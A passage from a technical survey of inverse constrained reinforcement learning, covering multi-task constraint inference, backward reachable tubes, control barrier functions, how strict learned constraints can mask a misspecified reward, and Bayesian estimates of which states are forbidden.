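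5. The learner returns to step 3. At the end it keeps the constraint that does best on validation data.

In the single-task game, the constraint player could gain by closing B1 whenever the policy went through it. Once the data include an expert who walks through B1, step 2 rules out closing it. M stays closed because policies keep using it and no expert does.

The learner has to pool the data from all tasks before it learns the constraint. Suppose it instead trained a separate classifier for each of ten tasks and averaged their outputs, where 1 means forbidden, and only one of the ten experts used a certain corridor. The other nine classifiers might each mark the corridor as forbidden, for an average of 0.9. Taking the maximum would be worse, since a single classifier could then forbid the corridor for every task.

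### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues give a geometric condition for identifiability. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of $|S||A|$ numbers that records how often the policy takes each of $|A|$ actions in each of $|S|$ states. The policy's cost is the sum of these numbers weighted by the true cost function $c^*$. The policies whose cost equals the limit therefore lie on a flat surface, and enough points on that surface determine $c^*$ up to scale.

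The lemma requires $|S||A|$ expert policies, or 36 on the nine-cell grid with its four moves. Each must be the best safe policy for its reward, breaking the constraint must allow each expert a higher reward, and no policy may be a mixture of the others. The experts must also take every action in every state at least occasionally. This last condition can be met when the constraint limits average cost, but not when there is a cell that no expert ever enters.

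Even 36 experts could not fully determine $c^*$. An agent can leave a cell only as often as it arrives or starts there, which gives nine equations linking the 36 numbers. At most 27 policies on the surface can therefore be independent, so several cost functions fit them all. These functions allow the same policies in the original environment if the limit is adjusted to match, but they can allow different policies once the dynamics change.

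Kim and colleagues consider identifiability too strong a goal anyway, because the agent only needs correct costs in the places its tasks will take it. Their weaker guarantee assumes that tasks come independently from a fixed distribution. It also assumes a finite set $\mathcal{F}_c$ of candidate constraints that includes the true one. For tasks lasting $T$ steps, the number of demonstrated tasks that the learner needs grows in proportion to

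$$\frac{T^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal{F}_c|}{\delta}.$$

With that many tasks, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that one of the learned constraints produces policies that, on average over new tasks, exceed the experts' true cost by at most $(\bar\epsilon + 3\epsilon)T$ and fall short of their reward by at most $2\epsilon T$. Here $\bar\epsilon$ measures how far the constraint player's choices have been from the best single choice in hindsight, and it shrinks as the rounds continue.

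The part about reward directly limits over-conservatism, because its proof bounds the share of new tasks on which the learned constraint would forbid what the expert does. With 1,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound requires 530 tasks to keep that share under 10%.

About 100 tasks are enough for this part, because the learned constraint must allow the expert on every training task. A constraint that would forbid the expert on more than 10% of tasks has at most a $0.9^{100}$, or 0.003%, chance of allowing the expert on all 100. Across 1,000 candidates, the chance that any such constraint does so is under 3%.

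Both parts of the guarantee are averages over tasks. If one errand in a hundred takes a household robot past a staircase and the robot falls down it every time, the average is only 0.01 falls per errand. A designer who cares about that errand needs demonstrations of it or some other way to learn about the stairs.

### Recovering the walls of a maze

Kim and colleagues tested the method on AntMaze, a standard simulation in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. They made the walls permeable and assigned a cost of 1 to each step spent inside one. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal in the rightmost column and two possible starting points on the left. The learner saw the demonstrations but never interacted with the real walls. A route planner chose waypoints on a ten-by-ten grid, and a low-level controller moved the robot between them.

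A constraint learned from one task included walls that did not exist, which would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate classifiers and combining them, by average or by maximum, also gave unusable maps. Learning from the pooled data approximately recovered the real walls. After one round, the learner trained on pooled data matched the experts' rewards and violations, averaged over the ten tasks and three random seeds.

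The experiment shows that a constraint inferred from one task transfers badly to the other nine, and that the pooled constraint can work for all ten. Because all ten tasks were in the training data, the experiment doesn't test the pooled constraint on a new task, such as reaching a dead end in the middle of the maze, where the experts may never have gone.

One task can be enough if the candidate constraints are few and well chosen. In another experiment, the robot had a speed limit of 0.75, and Kim and colleagues allowed only constraints that were linear functions of speed. The learner recovered the limit almost exactly from one task. A speed limit applies throughout the maze, including places nobody visited, but the designer had to know in advance that the constraint depended on speed.

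### States from which failure is unavoidable

Pooling tasks assumes that the dynamics stay the same. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* explains why an inferred constraint may not hold when they change. The paper distinguishes the *failure set*, such as all positions where a car is touching a tree, from the *backward reachable tube*. The tube contains the failure set and every state from which no choice of actions can guarantee that the car avoids the failure set.

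The first step of the argument is that no safe expert enters the tube, so demonstrations can't distinguish a constraint against the whole tube from one against the failure set alone.

The second step concerns what the classifier learns. In its idealised form, its score at a state $s$ is

$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ measures how often each of them visits the state. With an entropy bonus and no constraint yet, the policy visits every state at least occasionally. If the expert also visits every state outside the tube, the score is infinite inside the tube and finite elsewhere, so the learner recovers the tube exactly.

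Real experts never visit many of the safe states, and the score is infinite at those states too. Pooling tasks helps because it is then enough for any one of the experts to visit a given safe state. The paper extends its theorem to that case.

The paper tested the result with Kim and colleagues' method on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle. One version of the car could change its speed and direction easily, and the other had less than half as much control. Each learner trained on about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. A standard numerical solver computed the true tubes for comparison. The less agile car had a visibly larger tube, and the learned constraints resembled the tubes, with errors where the experts had rarely driven. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. The paper suggests that researchers missed the distinction because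 they usually tested agile systems.

### A car with different brakes

A car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. Suppose the demonstrator's car brakes at 6 m/s² and is heading for a wall with no room to steer around it. With perfect learning, the constraint forbids every state in which the wall is closer than this distance. The designer then installs the constraint in a car with stronger brakes and in one with weaker brakes. Ignoring reaction times, the three stopping distances are:

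| Speed | Strong brakes (8 m/s²) | Demonstrator (6 m/s²) | Weak brakes (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 8.3 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 33.3 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.3 m | 75 m | 112.5 m |

At 20 m/s, the constraint makes the strong car keep 33.3 m from the wall, although it needs only 25 m to stop. If the car starts 30 m away, it is already in a forbidden state, even though it could stop with 5 m to spare.

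The same boundary is too lax for the weak car. At 20 m/s it allows any distance over 33.3 m, but the weak car can't stop in less than 50 m. If a safety check brakes as hard as possible only once the car reaches the boundary, the car hits the wall at about 11.5 m/s.

Whether this crash happens depends on how the agent uses the constraint. A planner with an accurate model of the weak brakes can predict that braking at 33.3 m would lead deeper into forbidden states. To avoid all of them, it must start braking at 50 m, which is the right distance for the weak car. Planning doesn't help the strong car, because the constraint itself forbids the extra 8.3 m.

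The paper reaches a different conclusion about the weak car, arguing that moving a constraint from a moderately agile system to a less agile one makes the agent too cautious, even when the agent plans with its own dynamics. That doesn't seem to follow from the paper's assumption that the less agile system has the larger tube. An agent outside its own tube can stay outside it, and so can stay out of any smaller region within it, which means the smaller constraint doesn't make the agent any more cautious.

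To recover the failure set itself, the paper proposes, as future work, learning one constraint for each of several systems and forbidding only what all of them forbid. For the three cars at 20 m/s, this shrinks the forbidden distance to 25 m. Combining constraints this way would also remove false prohibitions that only some of them contain, but if even one constraint failed to forbid a real danger, the combination would allow it too. The paper also suggests learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics, such as whether the car is touching the wall.

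### Safety filters

Engineers often want something that corrects an existing controller while it runs. A *control barrier function* assigns each state a score $B(x)$, with $B(x) \ge 0$ meaning that the system can still stay safe. At each moment, a safety filter chooses the action closest to the one the controller wanted, subject to

$$\dot B(x,u) + \alpha(B(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which the score changes under action $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The score may fall quickly while it is high, but must stop falling by the time it reaches zero. The scores have to take stopping distances into account, so a backward reachable tube is a better basis for them than the failure set.

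*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* learns such scores with a variation of Kim and colleagues' method. It first learns a constraint from the demonstrations, then uses it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe and trains the barrier function on those labels. The experiments compared this with ROCBF, which treats states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, and with a barrier function trained on the true labels. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, followed by the percentage that ended in a collision or other failure.

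| System | ROCBF | Learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moving on a plane | 9.8, 0 | 80.6, 0 | 86.2, 0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 95.0, 5.0 | 99.8, 0.2 | 99.4, 0.6 |
| Car | 6.4, 69.3 | 97.6, 1.8 | 99.6, 0.3 |
| Quadrotor | 0, 75.0 | 77.2, 17.1 | 98.0, 1.5 |

For the robot on a plane, ROCBF never collided but reached the goal on fewer than one run in ten, which is the trade-off that defenders of strict constraints expect. With the car and the quadrotor, it rarely succeeded and usually crashed. The learned constraint did much better, though it still failed on 17% of the quadrotor runs.

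The robot's 150 demonstrations had many different starts and goals, but most passed close to the obstacle in the middle. The learned constraint still marked the outer parts of the plane as forbidden, which could block a later trip there. The paper says the method extends straightforwardly to several tasks, each with its own controller, but reports no test of this. The results also depend heavily on the cut-off between safe and unsafe states, which the designer has to tune on validation data.

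### Constraints folded into the reward

A designer could try to avoid learning a separate constraint by learning one reward that already includes its effect. In the original environment this can work perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that knows the constraints and infers the reward. They prove that, with a suitable entropy bonus and some room within the limits, a constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with the reward

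$$r - \sum_i \xi_i^* c_i,$$

where $\xi_i^* \ge 0$ is the right penalty weight for cost $c_i$.

Their example shows how this fails when the limits change. An agent has two actions and may take the second at most 75% of the time. The second action earns 2 more than the first, and with the entropy bonus the agent would choose it 88% of the time without the limit, so it stays at 75%. A learner that ignores the limit infers a reward difference of only $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, because that difference alone would lead the agent to choose the second action 75% of the time. If a new task removes the limit, an agent trained on the inferred reward still chooses the second action only 75% of the time, which is too cautious. If a new task lowers the limit to 50% and the designer relies on the reward alone, the agent still chooses it 75% of the time and exceeds the limit.

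Knowing the limit isn't enough to identify the reward either. Any difference of 1.1 or more would keep the agent at 75%, so the learner can infer only that the difference is at least 1.1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that an inferred reward works under arbitrary new limits and all small changes in the dynamics only if the learner recovers the true reward up to an added constant. The learner can't do this from demonstrations in one environment if it may consider every possible reward and there is more than one state.

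Part of the difficulty is *potential shaping*, which changes a reward without changing the best policies. Suppose a robot loses a point whenever it tries to enter a hallway and regains it whenever it tries to leave. If every attempt succeeds, each round trip nets zero (ignoring discounting). If the door starts to stick from the outside, the robot may need three attempts to enter and one to leave, so it loses two points on each round trip. A cost function can contain similar offsetting terms, which is why 36 experts could not fully determine the costs on the nine-cell grid.

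The designer can remove the ambiguity by restricting the rewards the learner considers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a rank condition that a designer who knows the dynamics can check. It requires that no nonzero combination of the reward features can be built from potential shaping and the safety costs. If the same function of speed is both a reward feature and a safety cost, the condition fails, because the learner can't tell a driver who dislikes speed from one who obeys a limit.

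### When an explicit constraint transfers better

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares inverse reward correction with ICRL when the reward is known. Inverse reward correction learns an amount to add to the reward so that the expert's behaviour becomes optimal, while ICRL learns an explicit cost function. Earlier experiments had suggested that reward correction, the simpler method, performed as well as ICRL or better, but mainly in the environment where the learning took place.

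Reward correction needs less data than constraint inference. Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples is larger for constraint inference by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, ignoring differences in constants. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is 100. The extra samples are used to find actions that would have earned more than the expert's, since the expert must have avoided those because of the constraint.

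A reward correction need only be large enough for the original task, so a small change in rewards can outweigh it, as with the penalty on a dangerous short route. Yue and colleagues work out conditions under which new rewards or dynamics offset the correction and make the agent unsafe. Such changes can't offset a hard constraint against the dangerous state.

Yue and colleagues tested both methods in four small gridworlds. The agent took a random action 5% of the time during learning and 10% of the time in the new environment. The reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four gridworlds. Reward correction learned faster, but in the new environments its policies entered forbidden cells, while the explicit costs kept violations close to zero and let the agent earn about as much as an expert. The test put reward correction at a disadvantage, because the goal became up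 to 15 times as valuable while the penalties stayed the same. A designer who knew about the increase could have scaled the penalties too.

The advantage of explicit costs is smaller for soft constraints. A limit above zero allows some visits to costly states, and new dynamics can change how much those visits add to the total discounted cost. The learned costs then no longer guarantee safety, although a higher reward still can't raise the limit.

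Forbidding everything off the expert's path would also be safe under a hard constraint, if the new dynamics let the agent stay on that path, but the agent would sacrifice reward. Yue and colleagues prove a bound on how much an agent loses by using the learned costs instead. The bound tightens as the old and new dynamics become more alike and the errors in the learned costs shrink. The proof assumes that every policy visits every allowed state with at least some minimum frequency, which a robot with one fixed route would not do.

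The safety guarantee covers only actions that were forbidden and offered a gain in the old environment, and that meet both conditions in the new one. It would not cover a second lion at B2 on the nine-cell grid, because entering the bottom row offered no gain on the demonstrated trip. A robot sent to B3 with the learned costs would walk into that lion, whereas a constraint that closed the whole row would have prevented this.

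## How a strict constraint can hide an error in the assumed reward

A learner can also infer too strict a constraint because it assumes the wrong reward. ICRL usually takes the reward as given. When a demonstrator declines something that the assumed reward favours, the learner concludes that it was forbidden, but the demonstrator may not have wanted it. A difference between the assumed reward and the one the demonstrator pursued is called *reward misspecification*. If the constraint is strict enough, the learner can reproduce the demonstrations despite the misspecification.

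*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) again infers a constraint from the lower-cost paths the demonstrator did not take, which works only if the learner has the right cost function. Suppose the demonstrator on the nine-cell grid took the top route to water the plants there. A learner that counts only moves will still mark M as provably unsafe.

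### The three routes with a wrong reward

In the earlier example, routes A, B and C had rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and every recorded trip took B. Now suppose that A is a quick but winding road that makes passengers carsick. No rule forbids it. The designer's reward counts only travel time and gives A a 2, but the driver cares about the passengers, so A's true reward is −2. With $\beta = 1$, the maximum-entropy model gives these probabilities:

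| Assumed reward of A | Forbidden | Probability of B | Probability of ten trips all on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (true) | Nothing | 0.705 | 3.0% |
| 2 | Nothing | 0.245 | Under 0.0001% |
| 2 | A | 0.731 | 4.4% |
| 2 | A and C | 1 | 100% |

The wrong reward fits the recorded trips very poorly when nothing is forbidden. Forbidding A makes it fit slightly better than the true model, because the true model predicts that the driver will take A on 3.5% of trips, and the driver never took A in the recorded trips. Forbidding C as well makes the fit perfect.

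Once A is forbidden, its reward no longer affects the calculation, so the third row would be the same if the designer had given A a reward of −2 or 2,000. The recordings can still be used to check the assumed difference between B and C. If the designer had wrongly given C a reward of 3, the model would give B a probability of only 0.119, and ten trips on B would be very unlikely. Forbidding C as well removes that check, and the recordings then fit any reward.

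More recordings can help, because a single trip on A would rule out the prohibition. At $\beta = 1$, a hundred trips have a 97% chance of including at least one on A. But a driver with $\beta = 5$ would take A about once in three million trips, so the error can stay hidden longer when the demonstrator is better.

Suppose someone checks route A, correctly finds that it breaks no rule, and lifts the prohibition. An agent that takes the allowed route with the highest assumed reward switches to A, and its true reward falls from 1 to −2. Lifting the prohibition on C first would not have exposed the error, because the agent would have kept taking B.

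### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) assumes a known reward because it is hard to tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. Liu and colleagues similarly write that the field as a whole makes this assumption because different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and fixing the reward simplifies the problem.

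Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised form of their version of the usual loop converges to the expert's behaviour if only one policy earns the expert's reward. Their intuitive explanation is that every policy except the expert's eventually becomes infeasible.

That intuition doesn't require the reward to be correct. The table shows what such a loop does on the three routes if the agent always takes the best one allowed.

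| Assumed rewards of A, B and C | Routes the agent tries, in order | Forbidden at the end |
|---|---|---|
| −2, 1, 0 (true) | B | Nothing |
| 2, 1, 0 | A, B | A |
| 2, 0, 1 | A, C, B | A and C |

The agent ends on B every time. A worse reward only means that the learner needs more prohibitions to get there.

Gaurav and colleagues list these equivalent combinations as an obstacle to learning rewards and constraints together. They also hypothesise that if the expert is suboptimal, their method will learn alternative constraints that make the demonstrations optimal. They did not test this, but the example of the three routes works that way. If a driver took B only because nobody had mentioned A, the learner would also wrongly infer that A is prohibited.

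Their experiments show that matching the expert's behaviour is weak evidence that a learned constraint is correct, even when the assumed reward is right. On one seven-by-seven grid, their method and an imitation-based one matched the expert about equally well, with dissimilarity scores of 1.26 and 1.29. But the mean squared error of the learned constraint was 0.04 for their method and 0.25 for the imitation-based one.

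A theorem by Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, leads to a more general result. ICRL normally searches for a cost function, a penalty multiplier and a policy in three nested steps. The theorem says that the multiplier is redundant if every positive multiple of a candidate cost is also a candidate. The learner can then solve

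$$\max_{c}\,\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E, r-c) - J(\pi, r-c),$$

where $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that the learner holds $r$ fixed and adjusts only $c$.

The demonstrations therefore bear only on the difference $r-c$. Suppose the designer adds an error $e$ to the reward. If the learner can add the same $e$ to the cost, then

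$$(r+e)-(c+e) = r-c,$$

and the fit is unchanged. When rewards and costs come from the same vector space, which is one of the cases in the theorem, the learner can always do this, so every assumed reward in that space fits equally well. Hugessen and colleagues use the theorem to simplify training and do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formula.

Among the three routes, the assumed reward is 4 points too high on A, and a learned penalty of 4 on A cancels this error exactly. The model then gives B its true probability of 0.705. The penalty corrects the reward, but a designer who reads it as a constraint will think A is dangerous.

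Hugessen and colleagues recommend keeping costs positive, so that they can only discourage behaviour. Such costs can cancel reward that the designer wrongly included but can't directly supply reward that the designer left out. This restriction doesn't help much when the agent must choose between routes A, B and C, because costs on A and C have the same effect on the choice as extra reward on B.

They also say that the learned cost can serve as a constraint in new tasks, with a new multiplier for each task. If the cost contains a correction to the reward, the new multiplier rescales the correction too. With a multiplier of 0.2, route A is worth $2 - 0.2 \times 4 = 1.2$, more than B's 1, so the agent takes A.

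### What the experiments tested

Hugessen and colleagues compared their method with Anwar and colleagues' on five simulated robots from the earlier benchmark. The full version of their method earned more reward before the first violation and had fewer violations on most summary measures. They caution that the two methods also used different algorithms to train the policy. In another test, on HalfCheetah, they varied the share of demonstrations that broke the constraint from 20% to 80%. Both methods kept violations near zero. Hugessen and colleagues' method earned more reward, but the difference was statistically significant only when 20% of the demonstrations broke the constraint. The demonstrators were at fault in this test, but the learner still had the correct reward.

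A follow-up blog post, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, comes closer to testing a wrong reward. The task was to drive a small robot car around a loop in the right-hand lane. The expert was a program that steers towards a point ahead on the lane's centre line, while the learner assumed a reward for speed alone. Since the expert wasn't designed to maximise speed, the learned cost had to account for whatever else distinguished its driving. The post describes the learned constraint as a "residual component of the reward function".

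The experiment also included an agent with the same speed reward and no learned cost, which shows roughly what removing the constraint would do. In simulation, both agents drove forward well. On the larger loop, the agent with the learned cost spent nearly twice as much time in the correct lane. Two other agents, one with a hand-designed reward and one that learned its whole reward from the expert, mostly stayed in the lane but made little progress. The learned cost usefully supplied what the reward left out, so it would be a mistake to treat it purely as a list of dangers and remove the parts that turned out to be safe.

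None of these experiments gave a learner a reward with a known error, let it infer prohibitions, and then removed those prohibitions. The prediction that the agent would then pursue the wrong reward comes from the mathematics.

### Learning the reward along with the constraint

A designer who isn't sure of the reward can treat it as unknown. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) assume the demonstrator is minimising a cost function whose weights the learner doesn't know. Their method classifies a state as safe or unsafe only if that label holds under every combination of weights and constraints that fits the demonstrations, so uncertainty about the weights can only leave more states unclassified.

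How much it costs depends on what behaviour the weights can represent. Chou and colleagues tried two sets of candidate weights on the same demonstrations of moving around a rectangular obstacle:

- One set had only two weights, for horizontal and vertical movement, but they could be negative. A demonstrator with negative weights wants the longest path, which would explain the detour without any obstacle. The method could not guarantee that any state was safe or unsafe.
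- The other set had 20 weights, all positive, so every candidate penalised long paths. The method recovered the obstacle exactly.

A designer can therefore be vague about the reward, but has to rule out rewards that would explain the demonstrations without a constraint. In the three-route example, if A's reward could be anywhere between −2 and 2, the learner can't conclude that A is forbidden.

The guarantee also assumes that the true weights are among the candidates. If the formula has no term for carsickness, they may not be, and the proof no longer applies. Chou and colleagues also had a simulated robot arm learn to serve drinks from five human demonstrations, assuming that the person was minimising joint movement. One of the limits it had to learn was a box around the customer that the arm should stay out of, because customers may find large sweeping movements aggressive. A person who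 simply preferred gentle movements might have given similar demonstrations.

Another approach, *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), learns one overall reward and then splits it into a task reward and a constraint shared across tasks. The designer needs to know only the space of possible task rewards. The method picks the split that makes the policies for the two parts as different as possible, which is a convention for choosing between equivalent pairs. For example, an overall value of −2 for route A could be a reward of 2 with a cost of 4, or a reward of −2 with no cost, and both fit the recorded trips equally well.

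Shah and colleagues, whose grid had one expert who liked grass and one who liked rocks, infer several rewards and a shared constraint together. Their method repeats three steps:

1. It estimates how likely each trajectory is to have come from each type of expert.
2. It adjusts each type's reward weights to fit the trajectories that probably belong to it.
3. It prohibits unvisited states, one at a time, for as long as each new prohibition improves the overall fit by more than a threshold.

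On a five-by-five grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. But learning the rewards didn't remove the ambiguity. The method gave water a negative reward for both experts and prohibited it, although either alone would explain why the experts avoided it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's condition for identifying a reward rules out this kind of overlap between reward features and costs. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, their method will treat a tile that the experts merely disliked as a wall.

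Shah and colleagues also ran the method with the deliberately wrong assumption that both experts had the same reward. Over 50 sets of demonstrations, the average log-likelihood per trajectory was −203.73 with one reward and −203.70 with two. They report that this difference is statistically significant, but over 20 trajectories it makes the data only about twice as likely with two rewards. The error in the constraint was 0.027 with one reward and 0.023 with two, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The wrong assumption therefore barely affected the fit or the constraint in this experiment. Having two rewards also seems to explain little of the method's lead over the older methods.

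### Whether the constraint contains the bad reward

A defender of strict constraints can reply that the wrong reward does no harm while the constraint holds. If A and C are forbidden, the agent takes B whatever its reward is. Uncertainty about the reward could be a reason for strictness, since an agent that can only repeat the demonstrations can't act on the designer's mistake.

This is correct on the demonstrated trip if the constraint covers every alternative, but it may not be correct elsewhere. Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL, is a good test because it learns its safe set without a reward, so a wrong reward can't distort that set. If its features count every action in every state, the agent can only mix what the demonstrators did in each state, and it stays off the winding road. But Lindner and colleagues' intersection experiment used only four features, all traffic hazards. A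 car on the winding road could score as well on all four as the demonstrators did. The safe set would then allow that road, and an agent rewarded only for travel time would take it.

A strict constraint limits the harm from a bad reward only if the constraint's features capture what the reward left out. For example, a designer who forgot about carsickness when writing the reward will probably forget it when choosing the features too.

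The wrong reward also affects the choice between allowed options. If some recorded drivers took B and others took C, and the designer overvalued C, a constraint that allows both can't stop an agent from taking C on every trip. The loss is limited to the difference between B and C, which is 1 point here. If training enforces the constraint through a penalty, a large enough error in the reward can outweigh the penalty.

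People also have reasons to loosen an over-conservative constraint, because it blocks useful errands. They will probably ask whether A is safe, and the correct answer is yes. By then the agent may have driven thousands of trips on B without revealing anything about the reward. If A had been open from the start, one test drive with a carsick passenger would have exposed the error in the reward. Such a test does little harm if A is safe, but it could be disastrous if A really crosses a broken bridge.

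### Checks that could expose the error

A designer can start by comparing the fit with and without the constraint. On the three routes, forbidding A makes the ten trips about 57,000 times more likely under the assumed reward. This shows that the reward seriously conflicts with the demonstrations, but not that A is forbidden. Changing A's reward to −2 instead makes the same trips about 40,000 times more likely. Each explanation changes one thing, so a preference for simple models doesn't favor either.

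The comparison is more informative if the designer limits the shape of the constraint, because a wrong reward may then leave no constraint that fits the demonstrations. When the shape is unknown, Chou and colleagues' method adds simple regions, such as boxes, until it can explain the demonstrations. If the reward is wrong, the method might need an implausibly large number of boxes.

To tell a prohibition from a dislike, the designer needs demonstrations in which demonstrators lose a lot of reward by avoiding A. They will obey a hard prohibition however much reward they lose, but will give up a preference if the loss is large enough. Suppose roadworks close B and C, and the only other route, D, is worth −5. A driver who merely dislikes A takes it on 95% of trips, while a driver who must avoid it never does. Changing the rewards can also separate the two explanations. If a bonus of 5 raises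 A's true value to 3, the driver who dislikes it takes it on 84% of trips. If nobody takes A in ten such trips, dislike is a very poor explanation.

The variation has to affect whatever the reward left out. Pooling tasks, as Kim and colleagues do, doesn't ensure this. If drivers avoid winding roads in task after task because of carsickness, and all the assumed rewards ignore carsickness, the pooled data will seem to confirm that such roads are forbidden.

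If no single penalty explains all the tasks, a reward may be wrong, but Lindner and colleagues prove that a shared penalty may not exist even when the rewards are known. The earlier agent, for example, may use neither of its two actions more than half the time, so only a coin toss between them is safe. Suppose the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0 in the first task, and these values are swapped in the second task. To make a coin toss optimal without the limits, the penalty would have to be 1 point higher on the first action in the first task, and 1 point higher on the second action in the second task. No single penalty can do both, even though the rewards are correct and the limits are the same in both tasks.

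Held-out tasks, which the designer keeps out of training, can expose both kinds of error. Suppose the roadworks trip is one of them, and the demonstrator takes A. The learned constraint gives that trip a probability of zero, so the fact that it happened shows that the prohibition on A is false. If the designer then refits the original recordings with A allowed, the assumed reward gives ten trips on B a probability of less than one in a million, so the recordings are now evidence against the reward. A designer who deletes the prohibition without refitting will not discover this, and the agent will take A when it is redeployed.

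## Estimating uncertainty about what is forbidden

A designer deciding whether to lift a prohibition needs to know how strong the evidence for it is, but a learner that returns only "allowed" or "forbidden" discards that information. If the learner instead estimates the probability that each route or state is forbidden, the designer can decide how much risk to accept on each errand. The designer can use these probabilities to loosen an over-conservative constraint, but some methods use uncertainty to make the agent stricter.

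### The probability that route C is forbidden

In the earlier example, routes A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and every recorded trip takes B. Suppose the designer trusts those rewards, already knows that A is forbidden, and gives C an even chance of being forbidden before seeing any trips. If C is forbidden, the driver has to take B. If C is allowed, the maximum-entropy model with $\beta = 1$ gives B a probability of $e/(e+1)$, or 0.731. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how well it predicted the trips. If $q$ is the prior probability that C is forbidden, then after $n$ trips on B it becomes

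$$P(\text{C forbidden}) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,0.731^n}.$$

With $q = 0.5$, this is 0.72 after three trips and 0.96 after ten.

The same calculation works if the designer is also unsure about A. If each route starts with a 50% chance of being forbidden, three trips raise that probability to 98% for A and 72% for C. A learner that only maximises the likelihood discards this difference.

The designer sets a risk threshold and allows C if the probability that it is forbidden is below the threshold. The earlier comparison of harms and benefits gave thresholds from 0.1%, when the danger was a lion, to 25%, when it was a scratched table leg. With an even prior, the probability starts at 50%, above all of these thresholds. Each trip on B raises it further, because the trip is certain if C is forbidden and only likely if it isn't. The designer can allow C only if the prior is low enough or other evidence,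 such as a trip on C, shows that it is likely enough to be allowed.

Suppose the prior is 1% and the threshold is 10%. After three trips, the probability that C is forbidden is 2.5%, so the agent may use C. On the eighth trip the probability passes 10%, and the agent may no longer use C, although nobody has found anything wrong with it. The table lists the probability after ten trips for several priors and values of $\beta$.

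| Prior that C is forbidden | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 51.7% |
| 10% | 99.1% | 71.8% | 10.6% |
| 1% | 91.2% | 18.8% | 1.1% |

A driver with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random and would be very unlikely to avoid C ten times if it were open, while a driver with $\beta = 5$ would rarely take C even if it were open. Better demonstrators therefore provide weaker evidence that C is forbidden, and a designer who underestimates their skill will make the agent too cautious. The designer can't determine $\beta$ from the recordings, because if A and C are both forbidden, ten trips on B are certain whatever the value of $\beta$.

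If the ten trips reflect one choice repeated out of habit, an even prior rises only to 58% instead of 96%.

### Missing knowledge and random events

Uncertainty about whether C is forbidden is *epistemic*, meaning it comes from missing data, and more demonstrations or a reliable answer could remove it. Randomness in the environment, such as a car skidding on ice, is *aleatoric* uncertainty. More data can improve the estimate of how often the car skids, but can't remove the randomness.

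Uncertainty about a rule and randomness in outcomes can lead to the same expected number of violations but call for different responses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that road C is forbidden, and that a car on a second, icy road skids off it on 10% of trips, which also counts as a violation. Over ten trips, the expected number of violations is one on either road. On road C, there is a 90% chance of no violations and a 10% chance that all ten trips are violations. On the icy road, there is a 65% chance of at least one skid. Finding out whether road C is forbidden would remove the risk there, but the icy road needs slower driving or better tyres.

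Confusing the two can also make a learned constraint too strict. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that human experts often act cautiously when outcomes are random. A driver may stay a metre away from an icy edge in case the car slides. A learner that assumes the car always goes where the driver steers it may infer that driving within that metre is forbidden, because the driver gave up some reward to avoid it.

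### Bayesian inference over sets of constraints

With 20 states that might each be forbidden, there are about a million possible sets of prohibitions, and the number doubles with every further state. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate probabilities over such sets with a method called Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL). It relies on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which wanders through the possible sets and spends more time on the probable ones. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) describes the steps for a related method that learns from an expert's preferences between demonstrations:

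1. The algorithm picks one feature at random.
2. It either proposes a new yes-or-no value for whether the feature is a constraint, or proposes a new penalty weight close to the old one.
3. It recalculates how probable the data are under the proposal.
4. It compares this with the previous value and accepts or rejects the proposal.

In general, the share of samples in which a feature is a constraint estimates the probability that it is one.

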